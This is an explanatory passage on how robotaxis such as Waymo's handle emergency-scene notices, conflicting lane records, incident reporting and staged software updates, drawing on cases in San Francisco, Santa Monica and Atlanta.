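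Emergencies require faster messages. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices into its software, but Cooper could not commit to this at the hearing, KQED reports. The fire department's deputy chief said a firefighter had to leave other work to deal with a car that had entered such an area. California's law on driverless cars and emergency crews now provides for electronic boundaries around emergency scenes, and the city expects Waymo to comply with them, according to SFCTA.

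Digital rules create a new gap when the record and the road disagree. Suppose the record shows the left lane closed until 5 a.m., but the crew has moved its cones to the right lane because of a burst pipe. A human driver would follow the cones. For a robot, a developer has to decide which source prevails. The safer choice is for the car to treat a lane as open only when both sources show it open. An outdated record would then keep an entire fleet off an empty road, which is a nuisance, but wrongly treating a closed lane as open would send the fleet towards the workers.

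A network connection helps a robot apply an incomplete rule or norm when the missing part is a fact that somebody else has and can send in time, such as a power cut or a closed ramp. It helps less when the missing part is a judgment, because no record can specify how slowly a careful driver should pass a particular school on a wet morning. A company can make its cars consistent by sending them all the same speed, but this applies one developer's judgment to streets the developer has never seen. Even if a public body chose and published the speed, the fleet would still share one interpretation.

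Incident data can help reveal a bad reading of a rule, though current reporting arrangements mostly cover crashes. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision to the federal regulator on the day it happened, and the report led to an investigation five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). But the regulator learned about the school-bus incident in Atlanta, which was not a crash, from the media. A shared record of such near misses would let other companies correct their cars before they met the same situation. Companies have reasons to resist sharing this information. Waymo at first declined to reveal how many cars had stalled in the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

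A company can also limit correlated error by updating a few cars first. If 50 cars out of 1,000 receive a wrong reading and somebody notices, the other 950 never make the mistake. This works only if the situation arises during the trial. According to NHTSA, the software that sent Waymo's cars past school buses had already reached most of the fleet when the first case the company traced to it occurred. A longer trial might have caught the problem, but lengthening the trial for every update would also delay updates that correct a danger.
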